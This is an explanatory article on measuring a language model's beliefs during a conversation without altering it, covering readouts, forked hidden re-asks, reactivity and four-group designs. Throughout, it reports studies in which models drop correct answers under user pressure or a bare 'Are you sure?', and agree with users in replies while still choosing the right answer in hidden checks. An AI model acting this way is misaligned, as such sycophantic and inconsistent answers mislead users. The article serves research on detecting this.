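# Measuring What a Language Model Believes During a Conversation Without Changing the Conversation

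## What counts as a model's belief during a dialogue

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is and adding one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers often describe the models as believing things, and some of the behaviour they most want to detect makes no sense without that description. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so a test for it needs some account of what the model believes. In a conversation, that account has to specify the point it applies to, because the model's answers can change from one exchange to the next. It is also difficult to obtain, because a question put to the model partway through becomes part of the text it continues. A readout is any procedure that measures what a model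 believes at a given point.

In a made-up conversation, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. The user objects that he grew up in Australia and that the capital is Sydney. The model apologizes, concedes that he may well be right, and says it can no longer tell which of the two cities is the capital. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, count a user's message and the reply to it as one turn, with turn 0 as the point before anyone has written anything, so this conversation has run for two turns. What does the model now believe the capital is?

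Real models waver like this. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors from February 2026, on five propositions as settled as 2 + 2 = 4. Some of the older models, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, first rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain but accepted it after the user argued that the user and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. The printed conversations are selected examples, so they show that such reversals happen, but not how often. Some of the newer models held out longer.

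Sokol and colleagues also distinguish endorsing a claim from suspending judgement on it. A model endorses a claim when its output presents the claim as true. It suspends judgement when it explicitly withholds endorsement from both the claim and its negation. A reply that admits some doubt but still affirms Canberra does not qualify. By these definitions, the reply at turn 2 is a suspension. However, the definitions classify replies, which may or may not match anything inside the model.

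### How a model gets from a dialogue to an answer

The context is all the text that the model has received or written so far, including text the user may never see, such as the developer's instructions. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms the result. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Each layer adds its output to the token's running total, called the residual stream, which is the main channel between layers. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's numbers at the last layer, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024)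 explains, so anything in the dialogue that affects the answer has to reach that point.

The model uses those final numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where z is the logit and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that after turn 2 someone asks for the capital in one word, and the only possible tokens are Canberra, with a logit of 6, and Sydney, with a logit of 4. These logits give Canberra 88 per cent of the probability at temperature 1, 98 per cent at temperature 0.5 and 73 per cent at temperature 2. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process. A single answer of "Sydney" is therefore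 weak evidence of what the model believes, because at temperature 1 the model would give that answer about one time in eight even though it assigns Canberra a much higher probability.

Training fixes the weights, the numbers that govern all of these computations, and a conversation does not alter them. A model without outside memory therefore has no state beyond what its context determines. The key-value cache, which stores some results for every past token so that the program need not compute them again, adds no information. According to a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026), the tokens determine the cache's contents, and any randomness in those contents comes from sampling the tokens. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cache matters in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Six small models, with between 135 million and 4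 billion parameters, generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and for each model the two texts were identical. Their argument depends on the architecture, not the size, so it should also apply to larger models of the same design.

This makes measurement much easier, because anyone with the complete context and the same weights can restore the model's state after turn 2. Chat services do this routinely. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that only minor numerical drift results from rounding. Later tokens also don't change the activations of earlier tokens, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls causal prefix invariance. A question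 added after turn 2 therefore can't change what the model computed during turn 2, but it can affect later turns if it stays in the context.

The complete context may include text the user doesn't see, such as notes from earlier sessions and the reasoning many models write before they answer. Smolin and Wilder measured how much the reasoning matters by having two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case several times and asking repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Differences between the stretches accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A researcher who copies only the visible messages of the Canberra conversation may therefore restore a rather different state. The state will also differ if a service switches to another model partway through, because different weights produce different activations from the same text.

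### Belief as an answer or an action

The most practical definition comes from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They identify belief with something an observer can record from outside. It is either the answer y that a model gives to a question x, drawn from a distribution p(y | x), or the action that the model picks from a set of available ones, such as which software tool to call. A belief shift is a change in that distribution once some context c precedes the question:

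p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here ∅ stands for an empty context. In the Canberra case, x is the question about the capital and c is the two turns. If the model would answer "Canberra" 99% of the time at turn 0 and 60% of the time after turn 2, its belief has shifted by 39 percentage points, even though Canberra is still its most likely answer. An action, for comparison, might be the model's choice of city when it addresses a letter to the Australian parliament.

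This definition works on models whose internals outsiders cannot access, and it lets us measure how much a model wavers. However, it cannot separate a belief from the response to one particular question. Geng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that outward answers need not match internal belief, and in their experiments answers and actions did not always shift by the same amount. Different wordings of x may also produce different distributions, and the definition does not specify which one is the belief.

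Smolin and Wilder avoid the wording problem by treating belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects only noisily. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with an unknown result. For every case they put 16 different requests to the model, some for a probability and some for a decision. They then fitted a single number between 0 and 1 to all the replies, with the odds of a "yes" rising steadily as that number rose. For the most capable models, this number put held-out replies in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, which it could not have done if the replies had nothing in common. A plain request for a probability recovered more than 90 per cent of that predictive power in the best models and considerably less in weak ones. One well-chosen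 question therefore measures a strong model's belief reasonably well, at least in one-off decisions where no user is pushing back.

### Stricter standards

According to Herrmann and Levinstein, it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a model if it has an internal representation of truth, meaning a way of marking sentences as true or false that it uses when generating text. They set four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

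Accuracy requires a readout to be correct on questions the model should be able to answer. A readout that could not distinguish "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from "Perth is the capital of Australia" at turn 0 would be useless after turn 2. But passing this test proves little, because truth correlates with other properties, such as being widely believed, in most sets of test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, classifiers that read truth or falsity off a model's activations, which scored above 80 per cent on common facts. When they added negated sentences to the test, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, evidently because the probes had learned something other than truth.

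A test of coherence would have caught the fault. Coherence requires a readout that rates "Canberra is the capital" as true to rate "Canberra is not the capital" as false, to give the same result when the sentence is reworded, and to handle compounds such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is on the coast". Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so a readout that works on capitals should also work on arithmetic. This requirement is partly practical, because only a uniform readout lets researchers measure belief on topics where nobody has already checked the answers.

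The use standard requires that the model rely on the representation. To test this, a researcher can alter the activations that supposedly encode "true" so that they encode "false", then check whether the model changes its answer about the capital and the address on the letter. Adding a chosen direction to the activations in this way is called steering. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The directions generalised across subjects when the probes had been trained on diverse data.

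Another version of the use standard needs no access to activations. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability in one context and a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. They check whether the decisions contain information about the true outcome that the reported probabilities left out, and whether the decisions move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. On medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions did use information that their reported probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

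Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that the four standards also admit states that are not beliefs. People sometimes accept a claim for a purpose and act on it without believing it, as a barrister may act on the assumption that a client is innocent. An acceptance can guide output, fit with other claims and appear across subjects, so it could pass every test above. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. This is a serious problem especially for the Canberra case, because a model that goes along with the user could either believe the claim or merely accept it (social psychologists similarly separate compliance from "private acceptance", which is a real change of belief). Friedman and Duede propose observing behaviour across many contexts. A reading taken after turn 2 is more informative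 if the researcher also knows what the model does once the user stops insisting, or when the answer has practical consequences.

The four standards also do not cover change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs at one point in a conversation should relate to its beliefs at another. The textbook rule is that a rational agent conditions on what it has learned. If P₀ is the old degree of belief and E the new evidence, the new degree of belief is P₀( · | E). By that rule a shift is not automatically a fault, and some movement at turn 2 might be proper, since people who grew up in a country usually know its capital. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, have started to test whether beliefs stay consistent as a context grows. They use multiple-choice questions in which any option counts as correct,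 so that a model's skill at the task does not confound the result.

### Stored, answered, represented

Much of the difficulty in saying what the model believes after turn 2 comes from treating three questions as one: what it has stored from training, what it would answer now, and what it represents internally now.

Stored belief corresponds to what philosophers call a dispositional attitude. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a sleeper who still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and suggests that a neural network would encode such attitudes in its weights. The user's objection doesn't change the model's belief in this sense, because the weights are the same at turn 2 as at turn 0. None of the usual readouts measures stored belief directly. The normal substitute is to ask the model at turn 0, but even then it answers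 in a context, though a very short one.

The answer a model would give now, Geng and colleagues' p(y | x, c), can change during a conversation. The model's current representation is in its activations, where Chalmers would look for occurrent attitudes, those active at a given time. Lampinen and colleagues found that this representation can change along with the answer. They trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to separate factual from non-factual answers, and then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The classifier's readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings on questions about the model's own experience reversed. The weights were identical throughout, so a model's current representation can differ from what it has stored. The reversal alone does not show whether the model's view changed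 or the classifier stopped tracking truth.

It also helps to specify what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder separate the model, defined by its weights, from the instance, which is the model plus a particular context. In the blog post *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder asks whether the holder is the base model, the model with its standing instructions, or the model with the entire conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the bare model, though they also consider the persona, the stable character that a model adopts, a strong candidate. The instance is the sensible choice for a measurement taken mid-dialogue. It is then consistent to say that the model has Canberra stored but that this instance no longer endorses it after turn 2.

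The ways of taking a reading at that point fall into four families:

- An in-line question asks the model within the conversation which city is the capital, and both the question and the answer stay in the context for turn 3.
- A hidden re-ask puts the same question in a fork, a copy of the dialogue up to turn 2 that the researcher afterwards discards, so that the user's conversation carries on without it.
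- Probability scoring ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities, or the underlying logits, that the model gives to "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the next token.
- Internal decoding applies a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as truth from activations, to estimate whether the model currently represents "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true.

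## What a question left in the transcript does to later answers

Suppose a researcher asks an in-line question after turn 2 of the Canberra conversation, the model replies "Canberra", and the user goes back to arguing for Sydney. Because the model had already answered the question once, the repeat may suggest that something was wrong with its answer and make it more likely to change it. The reply also adds another "Canberra" to the transcript, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

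In this case the two effects push the model in opposite directions. If it had replied "Sydney", both would have pushed it away from Canberra. Psychologists call this problem reactivity, meaning that measuring something changes it. The size and direction of the change depend on the model's answer, so a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### The pull of a recorded answer

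In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues isolated the effect of the recorded answer by deleting it from the transcript. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a smaller relative of the Google model that Lampinen and colleagues studied, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. In a second message, they gave it another language model's advice, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final choice.

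In half of the runs, the transcript still showed the model's first answer. In the other half, "xx" replaced the answer, and the second message mentioned the replacement. The advice either agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or also read "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and its accuracy (from 50 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten). Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions, and the model answered 2,000 questions in each.

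The researchers also needed to know how confident the model was in its first answer, but asking would have left a trace in the conversation. Instead, they took the logits for "a" and "b" at the point where the model was about to write its choice, rescaled them so that confidence matched accuracy, and converted them into probabilities. None of this enters the context, so the model has no record of its confidence when it chooses again. Researchers can't do this with human subjects, who remember rating their confidence.

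Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. The gap was widest when the advice opposed the first answer, at 85.0 per cent against 39.2 per cent. When the advice read "xx", which gave no reason to change, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed roughly 12 per cent of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues attribute those changes to random sampling and small differences in the prompt. The visible answer eliminated this variation, so a model that gives the same reply to an in-line question twice may look more settled than it is.

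Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information about the city. When both the answer and the advice were hidden, the model's final confidence had an average error of only 0.001, so the two-turn format alone did little to distort it.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this pull. The first was that the model copied whatever answer it saw. They gave it an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is even. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed the displayed answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when the display was accurate, so it was still using the question. The second was that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that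 all the relevant information was in the context. The pull remained, with the model changing its answer in 17.2 per cent of cases when the answer was shown and 33.2 per cent when it was hidden. The third was that any earlier answer would have the same effect, whatever its source. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, the pull disappeared, with changes in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was shown and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

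That last control matters most for in-line questions, because the reply to an in-line question always appears as the model's own. It also suggests that a reply's role label, not just its wording, affects later answers. In the experiment, Gemma had given only one earlier answer, whereas the model in the Canberra conversation has already said "Canberra" at turn 1 and wavered at turn 2. This design cannot show how much effect another reply has when the earlier answers are mixed.

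### A question as a sign of doubt

The same experiment shows how strongly a model can react to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer who applies Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, the new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this gives 0.63, a fall of 0.17. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule allows. In this example, a fall 2.58 times as large would leave confidence at about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice moved confidence only 1.10 times as far as the rule allows. When the first answer was visible, opposing advice still counted double after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing that answer.

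An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, so the formula leaves p unchanged. But when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched its answer more often than not, unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. At least part of its reaction was therefore to the disagreement itself.

Most of these results held in the other models Kumaran and colleagues tested. The table shows how much less often each model changed its mind when its first answer was visible, and how much more confident it became. It also shows how far each kind of advice moved the model, relative to Bayes' rule, when the first answer was hidden.

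| Model | Fewer changes of mind (points) | Rise in confidence | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.21 | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | no logits | no logits | no logits |

When there was no advice, GPT-4o almost always kept an answer it could see. When the advice opposed that answer, it changed it in 83.8 per cent of cases, only slightly less often than when the answer was hidden (87.9 per cent). A visible answer can therefore keep a model consistent when nobody disagrees, but do little to stop it from changing its answer when somebody does. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

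An in-line question is milder than opposing advice because it proposes no other answer, but its wording still affects how often the model changes its answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 198 difficult science questions to GPT-4o. When they asked the same question in separate, fresh calls, pairs of answers disagreed 22.4 per cent of the time. When they showed the model an earlier answer and told it to answer again, it changed 8.8 per cent of its answers. Telling it to reconsider raised that to 16.7 per cent.

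These three figures show both effects. A visible earlier answer makes the model more consistent than it would otherwise be, and a hint of doubt removes about half of that extra consistency. Neither re-ask gives the answer that a fresh call would have given. If a researcher has to ask in-line, neutral wording is better, but the earlier answer still influences the new one almost as much as it would have anyway.

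A more pointed question usually has a larger effect, though the size varies widely between models. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then followed up with "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." The models changed between 4 per cent (GPT-4.1) and 11 per cent (DeepSeek V3) of their verdicts. This follow-up combines a question with a request to reconsider, which may itself have prompted some changes. The task was also hard, with initial accuracy between 51.5 and 73.5 per cent, so some verdicts might have changed on any second attempt.

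In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked models only "Are you sure?" after they answered each of 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. GPT-5.2 initially got 133 right, then lost 72 of those correct answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro lost 2 of its 169 correct answers and corrected 7 wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 9 and gained 10. GPT-5.2 lost fewer correct answers, 30, when the follow-up was "You are wrong!" Saadat and Nemzer work for TELUS Digital, which sells AI services. They did not include a neutral re-ask for comparison, but random variation alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 72 losses against 6 gains.

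The effect has been known since at least 2023, when *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested it on ten models and seven classification tasks. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 27.3 per cent of answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. (The paper's better-known figure of 46 per cent also averages in challenges that tell the model it is wrong.) The models always produced their most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. Wrong answers changed more often than correct ones, 36.4 against 24.8 per cent, which suggests that questioning a model changes its answer more easily when it was less certain to begin with. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that an objection with no alternative answer makes replies unstable without moving them toward any particular answer, and that plain re-asking almost never corrects a wrong one.

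### A four-group test

Researchers who study people have the same problem. A test taken before a treatment can change how someone responds to the treatment, which psychologists call pretest sensitisation. Even asking people about their plans may affect what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests of this question-behaviour effect and found a small average shift of 0.24 standard deviations. Estimates for health behaviour are smaller. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* puts the effect of questionnaires at 0.06, and publication bias may have inflated an earlier estimate of 0.09, according to *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on two reviews that reached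 different conclusions, judged the case for using such questions in public health to be limited.

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design for measuring this problem directly. Two groups take a test beforehand and two do not. One group of each pair then receives the treatment, and all four take the final test. If the treatment appears to work differently in the groups that took the earlier test, taking that test has affected the results.

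The design carries over easily to language models. The earlier test becomes the in-line question, and the treatment becomes pressure from the user. All four groups can start from copies of the same transcript, so the researcher does not have to rely on random assignment to make them comparable. In the Canberra case, each copy would run to the end of turn 2. Two copies would then include the question about the capital and the model's reply, while the other two would include an unrelated exchange of similar length. In one copy of each pair, the user would then argue for Sydney, and in the other the user would change the subject. Every copy would end with the same request to name the capital in one word. That request can be reactive too, but it comes last, so it cannot distort any later answers.

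The unrelated exchange is included because extra conversation can affect a model regardless of its content. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to running the two groups without pressure. They gave eight models 414 tasks spread over several messages, with and without two clarifying questions about a requirement the user had already stated. The questions didn't change the task, but they lowered average accuracy from 55.4 to 51.0 per cent. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy fell by 12 points on programming and not at all on database queries. The study measured accuracy, not belief, but it shows that researchers should not assume a question is harmless because it looks innocuous.

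The following numbers are invented to show how the full test works. They give the percentage of dialogues that end with the answer "Canberra".

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No in-line question | 96 | 60 |
| In-line question | 93 | 75 |

Without the question, pressure lowers the figure by 36 points. With the question, it lowers it by only 18. A researcher who asked in-line in every dialogue would see just the bottom row and report half of the real effect. The quantity to watch is the difference between the two falls, which statisticians call the interaction:

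(75 − 93) − (60 − 96) = 18 points

If the question had instead lowered both columns by the same amount, the interaction would be zero. The in-line readings would be somewhat too low, but the estimated effect of pressure would be correct.

Two more groups would separate the effect of doubt from the effect of the recorded answer. They keep the in-line question but replace the model's reply with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did. Suppose these groups end at 93 per cent without pressure and 57 per cent with it. The question alone then lowers the result by 3 points in either case, which is the effect of doubt. Restoring the reply makes no difference without pressure and adds 18 points under pressure, so the whole interaction comes from the recorded answer.

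Averages can also hide the question's effect. Suppose that, without an in-line question, every dialogue has a 60 per cent chance of ending with "Canberra" under pressure. With the question, the model replies "Canberra" in half of the dialogues, and those end with "Canberra" 85 per cent of the time. It replies "Sydney" in the other half, and those end with "Canberra" 35 per cent of the time. The average is still 60 per cent, although the question has moved every dialogue by 25 points. To detect this, a researcher has to run each dialogue many times with and without the question and compare the results one dialogue at a time. A single pair of runs would not be enough, given how often GPT-4o's answers differed across the fresh calls that Hao and colleagues made.

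Even the simple interaction takes a fair number of runs to measure. If the dialogues are independent and each of the four groups has n of them, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of q(1 − q)/n over the groups, where q is the share of a group's dialogues that end with "Canberra". For the invented table with 100 dialogues per group, the standard error is 7.3 points, so the 95 per cent interval around 18 points is about 4 to 32. With 400 per group, the interval is about 11 to 25.

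## Asking in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded

A researcher can avoid the side effects of an in-line question by asking it in a fork, a copy of the dialogue that no participant sees. In the Canberra conversation, this hidden re-ask takes five steps:

1. Let the dialogue run to the end of turn 2 and stop before the user's next message.
2. Copy the whole context, including the developer's instructions and any reasoning that the model can still see.
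3. Add the question to the copy: "What is the capital of Australia? Answer in one word."
4. Record the answer and delete the copy.
5. Send the user's next message to the original, which contains neither the question nor the answer.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to train a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot tries to talk a second model into accepting a proposal, for example about health or money. After each exchange, the program copies the second model's context and adds a yes/no question to the copy, such as whether the model is now more open to the proposal. It reads one token of the answer and deletes the copy, so the question never reaches the chatbot.

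### Why the question cannot affect later turns

Let cₜ be the context after turn t, x the question, y the answer to it, and uₜ₊₁ the user's next message. In the fork, the answer comes from the distribution

p(y | x, cₜ)

In the original, the model's next reply r comes from

p(r | cₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The second expression contains neither x nor y. The context after the next turn consists of cₜ, uₜ₊₁ and r, so x and y are absent from it and from the context after every later turn. If the question were asked in-line, the reply would instead come from p(r | cₜ, x, y, uₜ₊₁).

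This guarantee covers the probabilities of later replies, not their exact words. If the original and the fork share a random number generator, the fork uses some of the generator's numbers, so the original may sample different tokens. Giving the fork its own generator prevents this.

The guarantee also requires that the user's next message not depend on y. A user who follows a script meets this condition, but a researcher who reads the answer before deciding how hard to push does not. In Liu and colleagues' study, the answers don't affect the chatbot's messages within a conversation, but they deliberately influence later conversations, because the researchers reward the chatbot whenever the second model's answers become more favourable. With this reward, the chatbot gained full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 35.8 per cent when they rewarded only the final outcome.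 The answers in the forks therefore contained useful information about which remarks were effective.

Forks take little extra compute because the original and the copy can share one key-value cache. Suppose a dialogue has ten turns of 400 tokens each, and a researcher asks a 30-token question after every turn. Reprocessing the dialogue for each fork would mean reading 22,000 tokens, plus 300 for the questions. With the cache, the forks add only the 300 question tokens. A researcher can therefore use a separate fork for each question, which stops the questions from influencing one another.

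### When the separation fails

The equations assume that the context is the only thing connecting the two copies. Some consumer assistants have persistent memory, which saves notes from one conversation and adds them to others. If a researcher asks the question in such a product, the original conversation may later receive a note that the user is unsure about Australia's capital. The researcher has to turn memory off or use an interface without it.

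Tools can cause the same problem. In one test by Geng and colleagues, the model operates a border-control terminal, and one of its commands records a final decision on an applicant. If a fork used the same terminal as the original conversation, a decision recorded in the fork would remain after the fork was discarded, and the application would already be settled in the original. The fork therefore needs its own copy of the terminal as well as the text.

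A copy that lacks the model's earlier reasoning leaves the original conversation undisturbed but may start from the wrong state. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, received only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, and the GPT models returned theirs too rarely to support firm conclusions. If a service keeps the full reasoning in the context for later turns, a researcher cannot rebuild that context from a summary. The copy is complete if the service drops the reasoning at the end of each turn, or if it lets developers branch from a conversation stored on its own servers.

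### An early version

In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) started with 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer, such as who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. They sent five models up to four messages arguing for a wrong answer (Noah instead of Jonah). After each message, they asked the question again as multiple choice and left this exchange out of the chat history. By the fourth message, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly, ChatGPT on 50.1 per cent and Llama-2-7B on 78.2 per cent.

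Models often agreed with the user in their replies but then chose the right answer in the check, so Xu and colleagues did not rely on the replies. ChatGPT did this at least once in 26 to 46 per cent of conversations, depending on the set of questions. Counting its replies would have made it look more easily misled than the checks did.

However, they hid only the checks between messages. The first check stayed in the history, so each model could still see its own correct answer during the persuasion. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, showing models their earlier answer made them less likely to change it, so the persuasion figures here may be too low.

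The design also pushes the figures up by ending the conversation as soon as a model chose a wrong answer, so a model that would have recovered a turn later still counted as misled. Random slips add up over repeated checks too. If a model with a settled view picked a wrong option 2 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of its conversations would end with a wrong answer within four checks. GPT-4 got only 95.4 per cent of the questions right at the first check, which Xu and colleagues attributed to random sampling. Running every dialogue to its full length, with a fork after each turn, would show which changes of answer persist.

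### How much of the dialogue to copy

A fork with the full history measures the model's answer given everything said so far. A fork with only the recent turns may give a different answer. For example, a fork with only turn 2 of the Canberra conversation contains the user's objection and the model's apology but not the model's original answer. Copying only the recent turns is the right choice only when the product itself drops old turns, because the shortened text is then the model's real context.

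A researcher can easily measure the effect of the history by asking the same question in separate forks after the full dialogue, after the last turn alone, and with no preceding dialogue. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) describes a similar paired design that keeps the user's last message fixed and changes only how the earlier turns appear.

Asking a question without the conversation history tests what the model knows apart from the conversation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, generated 6,914 questions that contain a false assumption, such as why swimming right after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps. If a model corrected the assumption, the user pushed back up to four times. To find out whether the models that gave in had not known the facts, Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed each model the false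 claim and its correction, in random order and without the dialogue, and asked for the letter of the true statement.

Qwen2.5-14B chose the correction 98.3 per cent of the time overall, and still 95.6 per cent of the time on the 1,335 questions where it had accepted the false claim in its first reply. For the newer Qwen3.5-35B, which had to answer without reasoning, the figures were 98.7 and 97.1 per cent.

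These results are good evidence that the models had stored the correct facts, but they do not show what a model believed when it gave in. The check measures p(y | x, ∅), with no dialogue in the context, so its result would be the same before, during or after the conversation. The fresh answer is a useful baseline, but detecting a change requires a copy that contains the dialogue.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the models gave in out of sycophancy, to please the user. That conclusion is less secure for the first reply than for later ones, because the user has not pushed back yet. The model has only answered a question that contains a false assumption, and it may not have noticed the assumption until the two-option check stated it explicitly. Guessing also raises the score on that check. A model that knew about 91 per cent of the facts and guessed the rest would get about 95.6 per cent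 right.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the design of Xu and colleagues with six other models and described their hidden check as a separate, independent prompt. That prompt must have included at least some of the persuasion, because a question with no history would get much the same answers after every turn, whereas Llama 3.2-3B made 82.5 per cent of its changes after the first persuasive message. Papers that use hidden checks should state what text came before the question, since the result can mean two different things depending on that text.

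### Who asks, in what words, and with how much thought

In an ordinary fork, the question comes from the user, who in the Canberra case has just been insisting that the capital is Sydney, so the model may keep placating him. The researcher can instead have a new speaker ask the question or put it in the developer's instructions. Liu and colleagues write theirs in the first person, as if the model were asking itself ("Am I finding myself more open to what is being proposed...?"). In a group discussion, the researcher also has to specify whether the model should give its own answer or the group's conclusion.

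Indirect evidence suggests that the speaker's identity matters. Huang and colleagues added short notes describing the persuader as, for example, "one of us". On medical questions, Mistral 7B withstood all four of the persuader's messages in 23.8 per cent of cases with the notes, up from 4.7 per cent without them. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose only from 42.9 to 46.2 per cent. The notes described the persuader rather than the person asking the check question, so changing the asker could have a smaller or larger effect.

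The answer options also affect what the question can detect. After turn 2 of the Canberra conversation, the model has suspended judgement, and a question that offers only two cities would not reveal this. Xu and colleagues let models choose "don't know", and ChatGPT did so at least once in 17 to 44 per cent of conversations. Huang and colleagues allowed only yes or no. Asking for more than an answer can also change the result. When Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the models changed their answers sooner.

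Finally, the researcher must decide whether the model may reason before it answers. Liu and colleagues allow a single token, which leaves no room for reasoning. Geng and colleagues ask for a reason first and forbid hedging. Reasoning adds new text to the fork, and the answer then depends on that text as well as on the dialogue. For example, the reasoning might produce the fact that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, which could resolve uncertainty that remained at the end of turn 2. An immediate answer therefore better reflects the model's state at that point. If the model normally reasons before it replies, an answer with reasoning is a better guide to what it would tell the user next.

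Reasoning also makes answers vary more between forks, so a precise estimate requires more of them. If 60 out of 100 forks give "Canberra", the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. When the model answers without reasoning first, reading the probabilities of the possible answers directly avoids this sampling error. More forks make the estimate more precise, but they cannot show that the model held the view before being asked.

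### Stated answers and actions before and after a task

To measure how much ordinary work shifts a model's views, Geng and colleagues asked each model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same question again. The second question could not affect the dialogue being measured because it came after the task had ended.

In some tasks, another model argued against the first one for up to ten rounds, either in a debate or using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or appealing to values. These tasks covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the other tasks, nobody tried to persuade the model. It read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did political research online, and the questions covered 51 political topics such as gun control.

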